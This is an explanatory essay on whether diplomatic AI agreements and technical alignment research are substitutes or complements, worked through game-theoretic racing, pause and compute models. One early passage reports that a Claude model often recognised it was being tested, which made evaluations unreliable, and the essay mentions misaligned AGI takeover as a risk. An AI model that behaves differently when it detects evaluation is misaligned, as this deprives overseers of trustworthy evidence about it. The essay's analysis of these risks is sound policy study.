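# International Cooperation and Technical Alignment as Substitutes or Complements

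## What does it mean for the two efforts to be substitutes or complements?

Diplomatic and technical efforts both aim to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the diplomatic effort, states agree to restrain AI development or open it to inspection. The technical effort centers on alignment, the work of making an AI system act as its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Progress in one effort can change the value of the other. The two are complements if better alignment raises the benefit of further cooperation between states, and substitutes if it lowers that benefit. The answer affects how governments and funders should divide their money, and whether diplomats should push harder or ease off when alignment improves.

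### Alignment, agreements and verification

Researchers define alignment in several ways. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines it as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. The definition refers to the developer rather than the user because companies that offer chatbots to the public generally limit what users can get from them. It does not require the developer to mean well, so a surveillance system that does what a dictator wants is aligned with the dictator. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem".

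Developers cannot yet confirm alignment by testing alone, because some recent models recognise tests and behave differently in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often expressed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

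An agreement, in the broad sense, is any mutual restraint or inspection that states arrange; a treaty is the formal, binding kind. The newest agreements between the United States and China are loose. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would begin regular talks on superintelligence. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

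The missing piece is verification, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping to an agreement. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether an officer weighed an AI system's recommendation or merely clicked to approve it.

States have reasons to want both alignment and agreements. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. If neither state races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its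 rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3. An agreement that both sides can check is one way to avoid this outcome.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves reject this picture, partly because they think it leaves out dangers that also affect the winner. One catastrophe they list is a takeover by misaligned AGI, which alignment addresses directly. They also list catastrophes that perfect alignment would not prevent, such as a group using an obedient system to dominate everyone else, or a state starting a war to stop its rival from getting one. An agreement could address these dangers, but engineers would still need to work out how to build a safe machine.

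Governments that face a shared danger can still find it hard to cooperate. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also said they value AI for global competition.

### How the question arises

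The question usually comes up when people argue about where to put their own effort. In one online forum discussion, a participant argued that strong global coordination was "necessary and sufficient" for a good outcome, while technical safety work was plausibly neither. They considered coordination necessary because present institutions were not designed for superintelligent actors (AI far beyond humans in nearly all cognitive work) and might not adapt in time, even if the technical problem were solved. They considered it sufficient because states that could coordinate so well could choose not to build such systems while research continued. Another participant took nearly the opposite view, that a technical solution was clearly necessary and coordination was helpful but not essential, because it was unrealistic to expect the world never to build AGI.

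Part of that dispute depends on what counts as success. A permanent ban succeeds for someone who wants only to avoid disaster, but someone who also wants the benefits of advanced AI must still wait for alignment to be solved. Another point raised in the discussion, which the defender of coordination largely accepted, was that never building AGI would itself be a catastrophic loss of value.

Roko (2023) wrote in *Architects of Our Own Demise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that humans must both solve the technical problems of alignment and reach a stable political outcome in which they remain the main beneficiaries of civilisation. A commenter, Max H, asked whether both were needed. Max H thought that governance competent enough to stop everyone from building AGI would make alignment unnecessary, and that researchers with a complete technical solution would probably use it well. Roko replied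 that even controllable superintelligent systems would displace humans politically, economically and militarily, like an invasive species.

### Two worked cases

To make the difference exact, let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds and *c* the chance that cooperation between states succeeds, and assume the two are independent.

Suppose, as Max H does, that success in either effort is enough. Disaster then requires both to fail, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), so the chance of a good outcome is *a* + *c* − *ac*. Raising *a* by 0.1 increases that chance by 0.1 × (1 − *c*). Alignment work therefore matters most where cooperation is likely to fail, because it changes the outcome only if cooperation fails.

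If instead both efforts must succeed, as Roko holds, the chance of a good outcome is *ac*, and raising *a* by 0.1 adds 0.1 × *c* to it. Alignment work therefore adds little to that chance when cooperation is likely to fail.

| Gain from raising *a* by 0.1 | when *c* is 0.2 | when *c* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (substitutes) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Both are needed (complements) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

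These figures illustrate the definitions and are not empirical estimates. Whether the two efforts are substitutes or complements depends only on the sign in front of the product *ac*, which is minus in the first formula and plus in the second. Swapping *a* and *c* leaves each formula unchanged, so the same table also gives the gain from better cooperation at different levels of alignment.

Someone who thinks that two efforts are substitutes can still want more of each if both are going badly, and Max H recommended pursuing both as vigorously as possible. Suppose *a* and *c* are both 0.2. If either effort is enough, the chance of a good outcome is 0.36. Raising one to 0.3 adds 0.08, and raising both adds 0.15, slightly less than twice as much. If both efforts are needed, the chance starts at 0.04. Raising one to 0.3 then adds 0.02, and raising both adds 0.05, more than twice as much.

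Few people hold either view in its pure form. A more general version assigns a chance of a good outcome to each of four situations: both efforts succeed, only alignment does, only cooperation does, or neither does. The efforts are complements if the chances for "both" and "neither" add up to more than the chances for the two single successes, and substitutes if they add up to less. For example, if the chances are 0.95 with both, 0.6 with alignment alone, 0.3 with cooperation alone and 0.05 with neither, the sums are 1.00 and 0.90, so the efforts are weak complements. This can change even if views about alignment stay the same. If a ban without alignment comes to look more durable, and the chance with cooperation alone rises to 0.5, the sums become 1.00 and 1.10, and the efforts are substitutes.

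The same test applies to claims about necessity. If cooperation is strictly necessary and sufficient, the chance of a good outcome is *c*. Alignment then adds nothing at any level of cooperation, so the two efforts are neither substitutes nor complements. If alignment is necessary and cooperation improves the odds only when alignment has succeeded, the two are complements.

The weakest part of this set-up is that it treats success as all or nothing. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on Roko's post, expected both efforts to fall well short of perfection, with a poorly organised attempt at international governance and AI aligned just enough to keep an uneasy, temporary peace. In that world, the useful comparison is between slightly better and slightly worse versions of each effort, and whether the two are substitutes or complements may depend on how successful each already is.

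### Budgets, benefits and behaviour

People discussing the two efforts often conflate three questions: whether the efforts compete for a fixed budget, whether their benefits interact, and whether progress in one changes how states behave towards the other. The worked cases concern only the second question.

Competition for a budget is the most visible of the three. A researcher can spend a given year on only one thing, and a foundation can spend a grant only once. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Policy Is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* advises in its title putting money into one route when the other is blocked. But two efforts can compete for money and still be complements. Suppose *a* and *c* both start at zero, and a funder has eight units to spend, each of which raises one of them by 0.1. If both successes are needed, spending all eight units on alignment yields a chance of 0, while an even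 split yields 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The funder should therefore pay for both, even though every unit spent on one is unavailable to the other. If either success is enough, the even split yields 0.64 and concentration yields 0.8. Real spending has diminishing returns, which favours some division even then.

Budgets are also less fixed than they look. Guest and colleagues note that alignment makes AI products more useful, so companies already have strong reasons to pay for much of it. Public money spent on this work might only replace work companies would have done anyway. In that case, a government that moved the money to diplomacy would reduce total spending on alignment by less than the amount it moved.

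Behaviour is harder to put in a formula because it makes *a* and *c* depend on each other. Suppose both efforts must succeed, with *a* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.5, so the chance of overall success is 0.15. A research advance then raises *a* to 0.4. If states keep negotiating as before, the chance rises to 0.20. If they conclude that the danger has passed and *c* falls to 0.3, the chance drops to 0.12, and the advance does harm even though the two efforts are complements. If the advance makes agreement easier and *c* rises to 0.6, the chance reaches 0.24.

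Guest and colleagues describe two ways the harmful response could arise. Alignment work may create a false sense of security, leading people to skip precautions they would otherwise take. It may also move a system into what they call a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but still too risky for society as a whole. Both are related to risk compensation, the habit of taking more risk once an activity becomes safer. Guest and colleagues present them as possibilities to guard against, and think that with good safeguards, alignment efforts would be highly beneficial overall.

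Cooperation can also affect alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing undermines the prospects of technical safety research. If so, an agreement that slowed the race would raise *a* as well as *c*. They also note the opposing view, that alignment research advances mainly when researchers have more capable systems to study and to use as assistants. On that view, a slowdown would hold back alignment too.

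### Three kinds of technical work

So far *a* has stood for technical success in general, but technical work on AI safety includes at least three activities: making systems safe, measuring how dangerous they are, and checking whether others are keeping their commitments. One of these can be a substitute for agreements while another is a complement.

Checking compliance is the clearest complement. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, treat such tools as part of a field of their own, which they distinguish from alignment because it does not aim directly at making AI systems safer. Their open problems include confirming where a chip is located and what computation it is running. Casper and colleagues describe hardware that could attest to who is running what, where and how much, without exposing the owner's secrets. A method for proving to a rival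 that a data centre has stayed under a limit has little use until someone sets a limit, and a limit is worth more once a method exists to check it. (In their glossary, Casper and colleagues use "verification" in an engineering sense, for showing that a system meets its specification. That is a different task from checking on a treaty partner.)

Measurement could encourage international cooperation or discourage it, since an alarming test result might prompt governments to negotiate and a reassuring one might lead them to stop. Measurement also supplies thresholds that all parties can recognise, which many agreements would need. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies and governments may find it in their own interest to share risk thresholds, even with competitors.

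Most countries still have limited capacity for measuring and checking. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Chinese and international experts prepared together, used public information to assess 24 countries, excluding military uses. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference's proposals list coordinated evaluation and coordinated verification as separate tasks, so a country could make progress on one and lag on the other.

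Substitution is most plausible for work that makes systems safe, since a government that trusts its own AI may see less reason to accept limits on it. But such work is not always separate from measurement. Guest and colleagues class interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, with work that does not itself align a system but may keep a misaligned one out of use. Casper and colleagues report that researchers might also use interpretability to alter the harmful concepts they find inside a model. A government could respond in opposite ways to interpretability used for measurement and interpretability used for repair.

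## Can a safety breakthrough be used up by faster racing?

Risk compensation could use up the benefit of an alignment advance. If AI developers responded to the advance by building more powerful systems faster, the risk of disaster could end up about as high as before. The value of the advance would then depend on whether an agreement, or something else, kept developers from speeding up.

### Two states and a risky technology

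*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) uses a formal model to study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. Two states compete for a strategic advantage, which goes to the first to use the technology successfully. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period, both states see both levels and decide whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys also chooses between the most capable version its knowledge allows and a weaker one that it understands better. This choice involves a safety-performance trade-off, because the more capable version gives a state better odds of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

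At the end of each period, each state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up one level, so a state that is behind may catch up. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The race ends when one state succeeds or either causes a disaster. The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −*e*, while a disaster gives both −1. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a state minds losing. It lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. A state that waits may gain knowledge, but its rival may win first.

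Suppose researchers make the most capable version safer. The direct effect is that the chance of disaster falls or stays the same if both states keep deploying what they deployed before. The risk-compensation effect is that a state that had been waiting, or using the weaker version, may now find the most capable version worth the risk, which gives its rival more reason to deploy it too. Total risk rises when the switch adds more danger than the safety advance removed.

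A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. One state chooses once between deploying a weaker version and a stronger one, while its rival's behaviour stays fixed. The weaker version has a 1% chance of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 50% chance of winning. The stronger version has a 20% chance of disaster before a safety advance and 10% after it, and an 80% chance of winning if there is no disaster. The state picks the version with the smaller expected loss, which is the chance of disaster plus *e* times the chance of losing.

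| Enmity | Loss from weaker version | Loss from stronger version, before | Loss from stronger version, after | Risk the state runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.159 | 0.248 | 0.154 | rises from 1% to 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.208 | falls from 20% to 10% |

At low enmity, the state starts with the weaker version and switches to the stronger one after the advance, which raises its risk tenfold. Researchers would have to push the stronger version's chance of disaster below 1% to make the state safer than it was at the start. At high enmity, the state already uses the stronger version because it is so afraid of losing. It has no riskier version to switch to, so the advance halves its risk.

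The full model has the same pattern. Stafford and colleagues conclude that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. Safety gains are therefore more likely to help when enmity is high. This does not make hostility desirable, because in the illustration the more hostile state runs twenty times the risk before the advance.

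In the table, talks that lowered enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 would cut risk by 19 percentage points before the advance. After the advance, they would make no difference, because the state uses the stronger version either way. Diplomacy that makes losing less frightening, without restricting what anyone deploys, can therefore be a substitute for safety research.

Enmity also affects how a lagging state behaves. Stafford and colleagues find that a moderately hostile laggard, or one with little capability, waits to catch up before using a risky technology. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader will cut corners on safety to gamble for the advantage. If such a laggard catches up, the shared risk falls because it can then compete without gambling.

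### The performance boundary

The research group Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager to turn a related model into an interactive web app, the Safety-Performance Tradeoff model. Its central graph plots the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance is safer. Competition then gives companies a reason to move along the new curve towards higher performance and more risk, which in some settings cancels the whole safety gain.

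Companies stop converting extra safety into performance at what Modeling Cooperation call the performance boundary, where further performance becomes prohibitively costly. For a company already at the boundary, every safety improvement therefore lowers risk. For a company far below it, a series of small improvements may not raise total safety until performance reaches the boundary. Safety research may therefore do the most good where companies care least about safety, because careless companies are already at the boundary.

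Modeling Cooperation add two caveats. A safety improvement raises total risk only if it applies at every level of performance and the rule that decides who wins takes a particular mathematical form. They consider such a rise highly unlikely in practice. However, a safety improvement might also help researchers push the boundary itself outwards, in which case even companies at the boundary would use up some of the safety gain.

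The first caveat is easier to reconcile with Stafford and colleagues' result because their states have only a few versions to choose from, so a slight safety gain can lead a state to choose a much riskier one. A company that can adjust performance in small steps will usually make a smaller change. Partial loss of a safety gain is thus a more robust prediction than a net increase in risk.

### What a cap changes

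An agreement could serve the same purpose as the performance boundary by capping capability. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer picks a capability level *k*. The chance of disaster is *hk*, where *h* is the danger per unit of capability. The developer earns *k* if there is no disaster and nothing otherwise, so it picks *k* to maximise *k*(1 − *hk*). This expression peaks where its slope, 1 − 2*hk*, is zero, so the developer chooses *k* = 1/(2*h*). The chance of disaster is then 0.5 whatever *h* is.

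If *h* is 0.1, the developer chooses a capability of 5. An alignment advance then halves *h* to 0.05, and the developer raises capability to 10. Its expected earnings double from 2.5 to 5, but the chance of disaster stays at 0.5. If an agreement caps capability at 5, the same advance cuts the chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.25.

Neither effort achieves anything alone in this case. The cap changes nothing before the advance, because the developer would have chosen 5 anyway, and the advance changes nothing without the cap. Together they halve the risk. A binding cap can therefore turn alignment and cooperation into complements. The size of the benefit depends on where the cap sits:

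| Cap on capability | Risk before the advance | Risk after the advance | Reduction from the advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The alignment advance reduces risk most when the cap holds developers at the capability level they had already reached. A looser cap lets them increase capability, which offsets part of the safety gain. A tighter cap has already removed much of the risk, so alignment has less left to remove, and a complete ban (a cap of zero) would leave none.

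The advance also makes the cap harder to keep. Before the advance, a developer gains nothing by exceeding 5. Afterwards, a developer earns 3.75 on average by obeying the cap and 5 by breaking it and moving to 10. States would therefore have a greater need to verify compliance after an alignment breakthrough than before one.

Small changes to the formula remove the exact offset in this example. Suppose the developer also owns a business worth 2 that a disaster would destroy, so that it maximises (2 + *k*)(1 − *hk*). Halving *h* then raises the chance of disaster from 0.40 to 0.45, because the developer had been holding back to protect its business and now has less reason to. Suppose instead that it has no such business and that the value of extra capability levels off, with earnings of *k*/(*k* + 5) if there is no disaster. Halving *h* then lowers the chance of disaster from 0.37 to 0.31.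 It would have fallen to 0.18 if the developer had not increased *k*.

### How much would racing take back?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the offset in a model of a race between three AI companies. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all three. Going slower lets more safety knowledge accumulate, which lowers the danger at every later level of capability. In the baseline, the companies spend half their computing power on capability research, take 18 months to get through the dangerous period and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a published scenario and from assumptions, so they show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

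Gan then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies kept racing at the old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across several larger improvements, faster racing offsets between 26% and 34% of the gain, compared with all of it in the capped-capability example.

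Better safety research can even slow the race if its productivity starts low. When Gan cuts that productivity to three quarters of the baseline, the companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. They have little reason to delay, because an extra month produces too little safety knowledge. Restoring the baseline productivity brings that share down to 50%. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise find that faster safety progress can favour restraint, in a model where fear of disaster holds companies back.

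Gan's results also suggest that a cap and safety research are not always complements. A rule that sets one research share for all three companies lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%, a reduction of 69 points. If safety research becomes twice as productive, the chance is 44% with racing and 3.5% with the rule, a reduction of only about 40 points. Better safety research makes the rule less valuable, so the two are substitutes by the definition used here.

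This result differs from the capped-capability example for two reasons. First, racing companies in Gan's model keep most of a safety gain, so the gain is valuable even without a rule. Second, the common rule is so strict that it removes nearly all the risk by itself. It cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and stretches the dangerous period to 69 months. A milder rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, which gives safety research much more risk to reduce.

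On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan estimates what such an accord might achieve by supposing that every company raises the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%. In this scenario, the racing companies respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and the common rule, the chance would be 4.1%.

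### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Companies in these models can also cut corners by moving money or computing power away from safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

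They also identify a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though its expected value to them is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe caused by someone else would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

Extra resources per firm always speed up the expected arrival of AGI, but whether they raise or lower the danger depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. In markets with few firms, according to UChicago Harris, companies with more resources may spend enough of them on safety to improve the outcome. Alignment research that makes safety cheaper also frees up money, since a company can reach the same level of safety for less. If that saving acts like extra resources, it would help in a concentrated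 market and might do harm in a crowded one. This extension is only suggestive, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues analyse resources, not safety technology.

The capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safe is its safety tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine how the tax interacts with the price of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. In their model, developers buy compute and split it between performance and safety:

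- Performance is *p* = *B X*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the compute spent on performance.
- Safety is *s* = *A X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ), where *X*ₛ is the compute spent on safety and *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster.

*A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of spending is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When θ is large, a more powerful system is much harder to make safe.

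If a developer increases both kinds of spending by a factor of *c*, its performance rises by a factor of *c*^β and its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). Safety falls if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and the developer quadruples its spending. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster halve from 9:1 to 4.5:1, and the chance of a safe outcome falls from 90% to 82%. If θ is 0.5, that chance rises from 90% to about 93%.

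Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold determines whether expensive compute makes a race between identical developers safer. A higher price leads developers to buy less compute for both purposes, which improves safety if θ is above α/β and worsens it if θ is below. They checked this numerically for many sets of parameter values but did not prove it in general.

Alignment and cooperation may also become substitutes because of the threshold. Suppose states agree to restrict the supply of chips, which raises the price of compute. When θ is 2, the restriction makes the race safer. If alignment researchers then find methods that work nearly as well on powerful systems as on weak ones, and θ drops to 0.5, the same restriction makes the race more dangerous, because it now deprives developers of compute they would have used to make their systems safer. An advance that raises *A* does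 not have this effect, because *A* does not appear in the threshold. A cap on capability differs from a restriction on chips because a developer can obey the cap and still spend freely on safety.

### Evidence from people and from one developer

Most of the argument so far rests on models whose actors calculate their best response to risk. Road safety is a familiar field for checking whether people really behave this way. Modeling Cooperation cites seat belts and bicycle helmets, in passing and without measurements, as cases in which risk compensation reduces the benefit of a safety device without eliminating it. It adds that emerging technologies differ because companies take on extra risk to beat their rivals.

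Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to the case of AI, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants in a race lasting at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice increased that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

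If people compensate for risk, players facing a maximum risk of 60% should choose Unsafe more often than players facing 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han planned this comparison in advance and found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. But in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead.

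If racers do not react to a change in risk, as these results suggest, a safety advance delivers its full direct effect. The results also suggest that safety research will do little to slow a race, since the pressure to race comes from the opponent. But the test compared separate groups facing different risks and did not lower the risk during play, so no player experienced a breakthrough. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

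Some of the most direct evidence about AI developers comes from Anthropic. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company wrote that the model had shown unprecedented reliability and alignment in testing and early internal use. It added that staff had "accordingly" come to use the model quite broadly, often with wider powers and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. In a separate risk report, the company says its staff and customers use the model more autonomously than any earlier one.

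Anthropic admitted that its best-aligned model was also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, a point that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* singles out. Anthropic compared this to mountaineering, where a seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice by leading harder climbs in more dangerous places. The wider scope can outweigh the extra caution.

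This is a developer's own description of giving a better-aligned system more freedom, and the word "accordingly" makes the link explicit. It is weaker evidence that safety gains speed up a race. The model's capabilities had risen sharply at the same time, and Anthropic attributes the added risk mainly to those capabilities and the new uses they allowed. Its account does not separate the effect of staff's trust in the model's alignment from the effect of its greater capabilities, or show that the company developed its next system faster as a result. The company also became more cautious in one respect. Because of the progress it saw during training, it introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model in internal tools that let it act on its own.

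## Would solving alignment remove the reason to hold back?

Two rival states may agree to hold back because they face the same danger. If an uncontrolled AI would ruin everyone, neither state gains by building it first, and each can accept a pause as long as the other pauses too. Better alignment reduces that danger, so a state could again gain by building AI first. This could do more damage than risk compensation, because it could end an agreement that was keeping everyone safe.

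### A pause that lasts only while AI looks dangerous

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, models the decision as a simple game. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side wins a prize and the other loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both suffer doom, a much larger loss. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the side that does loses control with probability *q*.

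A side that breaks a mutual pause has a chance 1 − *q* of winning the prize and a chance *q* of doom. The pause is stable, meaning neither side gains by breaking it alone, when *q* is greater than the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the loss from doom. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, while below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

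The table uses a prize of 1 and a doom loss of 9 to show what alignment progress could do.

| Chance of losing control | Payoff from breaking a mutual pause | Payoff to each side if both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | Both pause, or both race |
| 9% | 0.10 | −0.81 | Both race |
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | Both race |
| 1% | 0.90 | −0.09 | Both race |

Suppose both sides are pausing when the chance is 20%, so each gets 0. An alignment advance then cuts the chance to 9%. Each side now has an incentive to break the pause, so both race, and each expects to lose 0.81. Further advances shrink that loss, but both sides remain worse off than under the pause until *q* reaches zero. If the two sides were already racing at 20%, every advance helps them, because they had no pause to lose.

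The threshold depends heavily on how good leaders think winning would be compared with how bad disaster would be. One commenter on the post suggested that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make winning enormously valuable. If leaders see winning as being as good as disaster is bad, a pause is stable only when *q* is above 50%.

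### When a moratorium serves each state's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to two states that differ in capability, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses to race or to pause. A pause is a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible, so one state still eventually wins. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*, where *C* is the cost of losing control relative to the value of a safe win.

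In Roussel and colleagues' model, a winner that raced loses control 15% of the time, while one that paused never does. They chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They acknowledge that such surveys leave much uncertainty.

The two states can end up in four "strategic worlds":

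- In Preemption, *C* is low compared with the fear of losing, and both states race.
- In Trust, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses, but races if it expects the other to race.
- In Safe Harmony, *C* is so high that both states pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The boundaries follow from two conditions. Let *ℓ* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. Let σ be technological uncertainty, which makes the more capable state less sure of winning, and let *B* = 0.15/σ be the head start that racing gives against a rival that pauses. A state prefers to keep a mutual pause if *C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*ℓ* − 1. It pauses even against a racing rival if *C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*ℓ* − 1. For two equally capable states, *ℓ* is 0.5, and the formulas give these boundaries:

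| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | Preemption if *C* is below | Safe Harmony if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Between the two boundaries, the states are in Trust. In the first row, suppose governments come to think loss of control would be less harmful. If *C* falls from 10 to 3, they move from Safe Harmony, where neither needs a promise from the other, to Trust, where each needs assurance that the other will pause. If *C* then falls to 1, they move to Preemption, where each would break any unenforced agreement. An agreement is therefore most useful at intermediate levels of danger.

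If the states are unequal, the laggard gives up restraint first. With *W* at 1, σ at 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Both pause when *C* is above 3.56. When *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner still pauses but the laggard races, and below 1.35 both race. When *C* is 3, two equal states could therefore keep a mutual pause that this pair could not.

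Alignment research might reduce the chance of losing control more than the harm from losing it. Suppose it cuts the risk that racing leads to loss of control from 15% to 5%. In the model, racing then also gives a smaller head start, because the racer gives up less safety. Even so, for the equal states in the first row, the minimum harm that would sustain a mutual pause rises from 1.59 to 2.93. If the harm from losing control, *C*, is 2, the alignment advance moves these states from Trust to Preemption.

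Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures; the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed later that year; and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't establish how a government would weigh that concern against losing the race.

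Some calls for restraint are meant to expire once alignment is solved. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asks for a prohibition only until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. People who hold this view would welcome the end of a moratorium after a real solution, but would worry that governments might stop believing in the danger too early.

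### The dangers that would remain

The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives a simpler condition. Two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* < 0.5 of finishing first.

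If a country accelerates while its rival is cautious, its chance of finishing first rises from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The country therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race.

Besides misalignment, Abraham and colleagues include in the shared cost the misuse of AI to make weapons and instability between great powers. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that accelerating gains a country 2. If misalignment accounts for 3 of the shared cost and the other dangers for 1, the total of 4 exceeds that gain and restraint is stable. Solving alignment cuts the total to 1, which makes accelerating tempting again. But if the other dangers account for 2.5, restraint remains stable after alignment is solved.

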